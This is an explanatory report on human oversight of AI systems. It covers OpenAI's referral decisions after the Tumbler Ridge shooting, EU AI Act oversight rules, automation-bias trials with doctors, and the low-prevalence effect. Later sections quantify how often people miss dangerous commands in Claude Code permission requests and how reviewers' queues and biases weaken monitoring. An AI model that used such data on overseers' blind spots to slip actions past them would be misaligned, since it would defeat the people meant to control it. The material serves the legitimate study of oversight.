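The attack came about eight months after the ban, and a rule about imminent danger will usually exclude someone who attacks that much later. The reviewers may therefore have been right that violence was not imminent in June 2025, and may have applied the rule correctly.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence with ChatGPT. A rule that requires all three would miss many people. For example, if each detail had an independent 50% chance of being mentioned, only one in eight people planning an attack would mention all three. Some attackers may also never discuss their plans with a chatbot.

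OpenAI worked on the new criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Mental-health and behavioural experts now also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary said that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it. This is weak evidence about the new criteria, because everyone involved now knows what the user did. A better test would be to give reviewers a mixture of old cases without the outcomes and count how many harmless users they would also refer.

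O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably took place before the shooting. In her letter, she does not mention OpenAI re-reviewing accounts it had banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to old cases as well as new flags. This takes reviewers' time, but they could start with the more manageable set of cases that staff had already escalated and debated.

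In its April statement on community safety, OpenAI still used the words "imminent and credible", together with the more flexible criteria. It said investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall risk in serious cases, but it did not publish those criteria, so outsiders can't tell how far the threshold has moved.

### How certain a reviewer should be

The cost rule for checking outputs can be adapted to referrals. On this reasoning, a company should report a user when

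*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

- *p* is the chance that the user will carry out an attack.
- *s* is the chance that a report leads the police to prevent it.
- *L* is the harm the attack would do.
- *D* is the harm done by reporting someone who would not have attacked anyone.

The two sides are equal when *p* = *D*/(*sL* + *D*). If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful report, and the police can prevent one attack in ten after a report, the company should report any user with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. Few people would call a one-in-a-thousand risk "credible and imminent", so a threshold that uses those words is probably far stricter than the 0.1% calculated here.

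A lower threshold has a price. In a hypothetical year, reviewers investigate 2,000 accounts in depth, and four of them belong to people planning an attack:

| Rule | Accounts referred | Users planning an attack | Harmless users | Planned attacks not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Flexible | 300 | 3 | 297 | 1 |

The flexible rule leads to 280 more referrals, two of which (about 0.7%) are of people planning an attack. That is above the 0.1% threshold, so the extra referrals are worthwhile under these assumptions. But suppose the police receive so many reports that they investigate each one only briefly and prevent only one attack in a hundred. The threshold then rises to about 1%, and the extra referrals no longer meet it.

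The value of *s* is also uncertain for Tumbler Ridge. Police had visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had at one point temporarily removed firearms, according to Financial Express. A report from OpenAI might have given already worried officers a reason to act, or added little to what they knew. The British Columbia government asserts in its lawsuit, as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but nobody can now test it.

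Some people would also reject the calculation itself, because it allows a large enough benefit to others to outweigh the harm of wrongly reporting someone to the police.

### What a decision not to report teaches

After Sangfor retrains its guardrail, its staff can test whether the guardrail now detects the threat. When reviewers decide not to report a user, the company has no similar way to check their decision. It bans the user and normally hears nothing more, whether the person was harmless or went on to hurt someone.

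OpenAI learned the outcome because the attack made international news. Until then, its records would have shown a correct ban and a decision that the case did not meet the threshold for referral. If a company trained a classifier on such decisions to predict which cases need a referral, the classifier would learn to leave similar users unreported. Training on more decisions made under the same rule would not correct this.

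If the police visit a user OpenAI did report and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the user may never have intended one. A company could learn more if the police shared outcomes with it, but it would then receive sensitive information about people who had committed no crime.

### The second account

After the ban, the user opened another ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but that it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. The company then gave the account to the police.

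This failure may have mattered as much as the referral decision. A ban keeps the company from helping a dangerous user, but also from seeing what that user does next. If violence was not imminent in June, any evidence that it had become imminent would have appeared later. Returning after a ban for violent content is a warning sign, and a reviewer who saw both accounts could have judged them together. O'Leary's letter mentions no flag on the second account before the shooting.

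O'Leary described a safeguard that failed, but the plaintiffs, according to Futurism, allege that there were "no safeguards to evade" and that OpenAI itself tells banned users how to open a new account. OpenAI's records from 2025 should show whether it was running such a safeguard and what it told users when it banned them.

OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to prioritize the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's experience suggests that this will be difficult, because when it banned coordinated accounts, their owners quickly switched to others. A lone user has fewer resources than a company collecting training data, but needs only one new email address. Requiring proof of identity would make returning harder, but it would also mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

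### Reviewers' time

A shortage of reviewers doesn't seem to explain the June 2025 decision, since the violent conversations, the discussion among about a dozen employees and the ban all took place within that month. But OpenAI's later changes are likely to give its reviewers more work, because flexible criteria require more judgement and experts now help with the difficult cases. O'Leary also promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. Lowering them would send reviewers more exchanges, and most of those in the queue are already harmless because real harms are rare.

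Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April statement gives the number of reviewers or the time a flag waits for review. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company can apply its own rule, because a reviewer who reads a flag several months late can't prevent imminent violence.

Queues grow quickly once flags arrive faster than people can read them. If reviewers read flags in the order they arrive, the wait for a new flag is

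waiting time in days = flags in the queue / flags reviewed per day

Suppose 1,000 flags arrive each day and the team can review 500. After 90 days, 45,000 flags are waiting, and a new one will wait 90 days for review. Doubling the team would only stop the queue from growing. A team that could review 1,100 flags a day would need 450 days to clear the backlog.

An operator can avoid most of the danger by having reviewers read the most urgent flags first. If 50 of the 1,000 daily flags are urgent, the same team can review them all on the day they arrive and spend the rest of its time on other cases. The low-priority flags still pile up, so reviewers need to read a random sample of them in case the software has ranked a dangerous one too low.

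Pressure to shorten the queue can also reduce the quality of each review. A reviewer can dismiss an obvious joke in seconds, but reading months of conversations to judge whether a user is becoming more dangerous may take hours.

### The case against reporting more people

OpenAI defended its decision partly by saying that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that police contact can cause when there is no strong evidence of immediate danger, according to Financial Express. In the hypothetical example above, reviewers following the flexible rule would report 297 harmless people, and police might question some of them because of a story they were writing or an angry remark they didn't mean.

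Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that a company can identify a credible threat only from patterns across several sessions, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. Reviewers may misunderstand a message they read on its own, but reading the user's whole history reveals a great deal about somebody who is probably harmless.

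Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warned in the same article that monitors could flag members of minority groups more often because of biases in the monitors' training data. Human reviewers could correct some of this, but only if they recognise the bias and don't share it.

More reporting to the authorities could also scare some users away from using chatbots for personal reflection or mental health support. If some of those users are considering violence, the monitor will lose evidence that might have revealed them. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, and users who don't know that people can read their conversations won't be deterred.

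Supporters of a duty to report often compare chatbot companies with therapists, whom the law may require to warn potential victims of a credible threat. Chinmayi Sharma objects that therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and bound by strict legal standards, while AI companies lack both the expertise and the professional accountability. OpenAI's use of outside experts partly addresses the lack of expertise but not the lack of accountability, since the company still chooses the experts and sets the criteria.

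One proposal would have an independent body set reporting rules, assess threats and manage data sharing. That body would have less reason than OpenAI to worry about bad publicity or lost customers. Someone would still have to read the conversations and identify the user before the police could visit. Another proposal is to tell users clearly when a company may share their conversations, which would cost little and wouldn't prevent any referrals.

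A company can also take steps between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, and may notify them when its system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. Parents don't get access to the conversations. In April the company announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. The parental controls arrived in autumn 2025, after the ban, and help only families that have set them up.

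### Safety review, quality rating and providers' policies

Apart from the manual checks for users who may intend to hurt someone, people at OpenAI and its contractors also read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors judge the quality of ChatGPT's answers. They consider whether an answer addresses the question and whether it is patronising, flattering or full of emojis.

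The two kinds of review expose users to different risks. In a safety review, a monitor has flagged the conversation, and the reviewer's decision can get the user banned or reported to the police. In a quality rating, the contractor grades ChatGPT's answer and doesn't have the user's name, so the main risk is that a stranger reads something private. OpenAI admitted that its anonymisation may leave personal data in, especially in shorter conversations. Contractors also reportedly receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may include their location.

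Users can stop OpenAI from using their conversations to improve the product. In ChatGPT, this use is on by default for consumers and off for Enterprise, Business and Educational customers, and changing the setting doesn't affect conversations OpenAI has already collected. OpenAI describes no similar choice for safety review. Offering one would largely defeat the purpose of the review, because people who intended harm could opt out.

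In September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over outside companies reading conversations. They allege that OpenAI misled users about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI faces lawsuits from people who say it should have acted on what its staff read, and from others who say too many people read their conversations. The two complaints are compatible, since a company could have fewer people rating answers and still refer more of the dangerous users to the police.

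OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledge that people may read some conversations. Perplexity, an AI search company, neither confirms nor denies this in its privacy notice, according to Tom's Hardware.

If a Microsoft customer runs a chatbot with human review switched off, no Microsoft reviewer will read a dangerous user's conversation with it, however well the automated monitor works. The customer's own staff might be the only people able to decide whether to call the police, and a small business may have no one trained to make that decision. The same conversation can therefore lead to a ban, a police visit or no human review, depending on which company's service the user chose.

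### Lawsuits and Canadian legislation up to December 2026

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in northern California in the months after the shooting. OpenAI told NPR that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised the week before for not notifying the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

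Thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers and students who witnessed the attack, announced lawsuits in early September. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, accusing the company of negligence, selling a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. The province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new secondary school.

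The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told reporters that under current law a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient. The product-defect claim rests on a different legal theory, so it could succeed even if the courts find no duty to warn.

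Eby's party then lost an election. In November his departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the incoming Conservative premier to confirm that the new government would continue the lawsuit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). The province was still a plaintiff in early December, when the court ruled on whether the conversations should stay secret.

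OpenAI had asked the court to keep the ChatGPT conversations sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, allowing the parties to conceal only a few passages, mainly operational guidance on making explosives and other weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she ordered the parties to file the rest of the complaints publicly on 8 December.

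OpenAI had argued for secrecy by citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on stored electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her ruling concerned access to court documents and did not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police. But it shows that confidentiality rules for reviewers can't guarantee a flagged conversation stays private once it becomes evidence.

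Four ministers from the Canadian government met OpenAI two days before O'Leary's letter. The company promised, at their request, to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. By April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety protocols.

The government then introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June, which would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). The bill would also create crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said that the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. For a case like this one, those details include how much evidence a company needs before it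 calls the police and how quickly a person must read a flag.

In September, after further press coverage of the case, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law. British Columbia has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

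CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that on 19 November a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on Bill C-34. The committee can amend the bill, which must then pass the House and the Senate to become law.

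## The EU AI Act: when the law requires human oversight

OpenAI wrote its own rules for when staff read a conversation and how they respond. In the European Union, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Some duties apply to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and others to deployers, the organisations that use it. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

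### How a use becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its purpose. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, policing, migration and the courts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives the exact wording.

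| Area | Example of a high-risk use | Annex | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | III | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | III | 2 December 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity | III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | A safety component of a surgical robot | I | 2 August 2028 |

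Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. A general-purpose language model isn't high-risk merely because someone could use it to reject job applicants. But a provider can't rely on a restriction in its terms of use if its marketing promotes a high-risk use, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note summarising draft European Commission guidance.

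The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also make clear that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and so has no material influence on the decision. This exemption never applies to profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour.

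The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of both high-risk and exempt systems. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim for care benefits is high-risk, even though the handler makes the final decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the handler reviews them. A system that flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent is high-risk even though a person investigates each flag, because the flag itself can delay a payment.

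Annex III does not mention monitors that look for misuse of a chat service. Its entries on law enforcement cover systems used by the authorities or on their behalf. Under the draft guidelines, for example, an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on its own behalf. By the same reasoning, the entries probably do not cover a chatbot company that looks for violent users and decides whether to call the police. The Act would then not require human oversight in a case like Tumbler Ridge, even in Europe.

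### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
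- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

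These duties don't require a person to read every output. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an employer might have staff read all the rejected applications from one group and a sample of the others. A reviewer who reads a sample can still meet the listed requirements, as long as they can open any case and change its outcome.

Article 14 does require a check of each result for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The checks are separate because a reviewer who knows the first verdict may simply repeat it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses.

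### The postponement

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

One reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for effective oversight.

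Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank with a credit system in use on 1 December 2027 could run it for years without having to meet Article 14. The exemption may be short-lived for systems built on language models, since providers often replace the underlying model. It is unclear which replacements would count as a significant design change.

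### A bank that drafts credit decisions with a language model

Suppose a bank receives 400 loan applications a day from private individuals. A language model reads each applicant's payslips, bank statements and credit history, then drafts a decision with reasons. An employee accepts or changes the draft.

This system is high-risk because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. The bank can't describe it as preparatory, since the draft guidelines say that a system plays a decisive role if it produces a specific recommendation on a case. It also profiles the applicants, which rules out any exemption. Software that only detected forged payslips, valued the house offered as security or assessed companies would not be high-risk.

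Suppose the model drafts a refusal for a self-employed translator because her income fell by 60% in the last quarter. The reviewer needs to see the bank statements behind that figure, which might show that one large client paid late. Without them, the reviewer can judge whether the model's reasons sound sensible but not whether they are true. The reviewer also needs to know the system's weaknesses, such as making more mistakes with irregular incomes, and whether it was unable to read any of the documents.

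The reviewer must then be free to approve the loan despite the draft. If the bank requires a written justification for every disagreement and none for agreement, or judges staff by how many files they close, the reviewer may formally have this power but rarely use it.

The power to stop the system matters when a mistake repeats. Suppose an employer changes its payslips and the model starts to read weekly pay as monthly pay. If 5% of applicants have such payslips, the model will produce about 20 faulty drafts a day. Correcting them individually works only if reviewers notice every one. Stopping the system protects later applicants until the provider has fixed it.

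The bank must also tell applicants that it uses the system. Before first using the system, the bank must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It can meet part of its duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules that already apply to banks.

### When a human decision counts as automated

The bank could have an employee sign every draft without reading it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs whether that counts as a decision made by a person. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person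 can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this article for the first time in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA had only supplied the score, and another company had refused the credit.

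The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the National Law Review, the score doesn't have to trigger the refusal automatically, and it is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice. If only the last step counted, SCHUFA could say that the lender had made the decision, and the lender could say that whoever signed the letter had made it.

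The ruling was about an outside agency's score, but its reasoning probably also applies to a bank's own language model, because if employees sign whatever the model drafts, the draft is in effect the decision.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that this is happening. If 98% of drafts are correct, a careful reviewer will accept about 98% of them, and a reviewer who reads nothing will accept all of them. In a sample of 50 cases, the two would differ by about one case. The bank can learn more by mixing in test cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

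It can also calculate whether reviewers have enough time. Four people working eight hours each have 32 hours for 400 applications, or just under five minutes per application. If a proper check of the documents takes 15 minutes, they can check only 128. Suppose the model drafts 100 refusals and 300 approvals. Checking every refusal takes 25 hours and leaves seven hours, enough to check 28 approvals chosen at random.

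The AI Act would probably allow this arrangement, since a wrong refusal usually harms the applicant more than a wrong approval, though an unaffordable loan also does harm. The other 272 approvals would probably still be automated decisions under Article 22, so the bank would need one of the exceptions, such as explicit consent.

### The objection that oversight excuses bad systems

Some critics think rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can nevertheless justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame that person. Green would instead require the agency to show beforehand that the algorithm suits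 the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.

His argument, which depends on how often reviewers miss a machine's errors, applies most clearly to Article 14's requirement on automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but someone can know about it and still trust the machine too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to learn whether reviewers press it when they should.

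Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of several safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, document the design, achieve suitable accuracy and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at the risks that remain after these other safeguards. A provider whose credit model is wrong a third of the time can't meet the accuracy requirement by arguing that reviewers will catch the errors.

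In principle, this is a good answer to the criticism that oversight legitimises bad systems, but most of the standards are missing, and providers of credit and hiring systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

The Act is a weaker answer to the charge about blame. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on companies rather than on individual reviewers, and a bank that allows five minutes for a check that takes 15 has arguably failed to give its staff the necessary support. But neither article stops the bank from disciplining the employee who signed a wrong refusal.

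### Criteria for choosing what to review

The Act does not specify how to choose individual outputs for review, but its provisions suggest some criteria. One is the severity of the possible harm. The high-risk category covers systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and oversight has to match the risk. A gas network's safety system therefore needs closer supervision than a program that schedules maintenance visits.

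Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed when it decides whether to add to Annex III. A mistaken ban may cost a user weeks of work, but a chat provider can restore the account, whereas it can't undo a police visit to an innocent person. A person should therefore always decide whether to report a user to the police, while software could issue some bans if users can quickly appeal to a person.

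A decision that affects someone's rights can justify human review even when little money is at stake. Wrongly refusing a loan may cost the bank only a few hundred euros in lost profit, but the applicant may lose a home, or may have faced discrimination that no one will notice unless a person compares cases.

Finally, the reviewer needs enough time and information to improve on the machine's decision. An engineer with two seconds to approve a command to a power grid can do little except accept it. The operator would do better to limit the commands the system can give, let the engineer stop the system, and have someone examine the logs afterwards. Delaying a decision on a loan or job application by a day usually does little harm, so a company that gives its reviewers only a few minutes does so by choice.

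## Doctors and programmers checking AI output: how often people miss errors

Even reviewers with training and enough time miss a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

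Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with partly faulty advice chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors with error-free advice.

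These averages include the three cases where both groups got correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

However, Qazi and colleagues' trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may exist because good advice helped one group, not because bad advice misled the other. An earlier American trial suggests that the help is small. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model and others only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of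 Medical AI* reports, and chance could explain the difference. The two trials provided the advice differently, so this is only indirect evidence that misleading advice caused most of the gap in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

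| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People may also be unable to tell when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot helped on average, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups rated its influence higher than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a student's sense of being influenced didn't show whether the chatbot had helped. The EU AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but Qazi and colleagues' results suggest that awareness alone is weak protection against it.

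### Approving commands in Claude Code

Programmers who use Claude Code can have it ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company published the figure while arguing that an automated check should replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

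A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that programmers are checking carelessly. Most of the commands are probably routine, so a careful programmer would approve nearly all of them too. Likewise, a bank employee's high rate of agreement with drafted credit decisions wouldn't by itself show carelessness.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but the comparison is imperfect. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, while they rarely have a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

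The 97% figure leaves out every command that ran without a request, so it understates how much people let through unread. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking. Almost all of those users have a rule broad enough to allow practically anything.

To test directly whether people check permission requests, Anthropic hired a research company to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

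The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them, and they didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Programmers protecting their own database might read more carefully. But the miss rate was 86% on commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, so programmers could do much better than the testers and still miss many.

Users can supervise the tool without approving each command. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on Anthropic's data on Claude Code, shows that new users interrupt Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience. Many users therefore seem to move from approving each step to watching the work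 and interrupting when needed. Interrupting is a reasonable way to catch a wrong approach, but it comes too late if a command has already deleted the only copy of a file.

### Rare targets

The dangerous command was one request among dozens of harmless ones, and psychologists have long known that people often miss rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and cancers in mammograms.

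Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference, although the special session may also have made the readers more careful.

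Signal detection theory separates two possible causes, a reduced ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones and a greater reluctance to report them:

*H* = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

- *H* is the share of harmful items the reviewer reports, and *F* is the share of harmless items the reviewer wrongly reports.
- *d*′ is sensitivity, or how well the reviewer can tell the two apart.
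- *c* is the criterion, or how much evidence the reviewer needs before reporting an item. It is 0 for a reviewer who leans neither way.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability.

For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 and a criterion of 0, *H* is 89% and *F* is 11%. If the criterion rises to 0.75, *H* falls to 69% and *F* to 2%. The reviewer now misses 31% of harmful items instead of 11%, but is no worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

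*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, with their criterion rising by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change consistently. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published, so the true effect could be smaller.

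The shift makes sense if misses and false alarms are equally bad, because most suspicious-looking items will turn out to be harmless. But if 2% of items are harmful and a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the greater harm of a miss offsets the rarity of harmful items, and the best criterion is neutral (0). Missing an output that helps with a weapon is presumably even worse, so the reviewer should favour reporting.

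### From mammograms to a queue of flags

In the hypothetical service with ten million exchanges a day, about 2% of flags are correct. That rate is within the range psychologists have studied, since most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. The monitor flags 95 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges, but if reviewers missed 30% of those 95, the service would act on only about 66.

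But reading a flagged conversation is more like classifying an item than searching a picture. In some classification tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. When one category becomes rare and people get no feedback, they start to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each decision whether they were right increased the low-prevalence effect, probably because it kept reminding them how rare the targets were.

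Reviewers of flags seldom get such feedback, because a company that takes no action against a user rarely learns what the user did next. Reviewers may therefore be less reluctant to report than people in laboratory studies, or they may begin to treat dark fiction as a threat. But Evans and colleagues' result suggests this may not happen, since radiologists don't usually learn at once whether a reading was right either, and they still missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

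Other evidence also suggests that the effect depends on the task. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence did not raise the miss rate even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

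Automation bias and the low-prevalence effect can push a flag reviewer in opposite directions. A reviewer who trusts the monitor too much will confirm its false alarms and ban innocent users. One who has dismissed 50 flags in a row may dismiss the next one even though it is real. It's hard to predict from the medical trials which effect would be stronger.

### When the pair does worse than one alone

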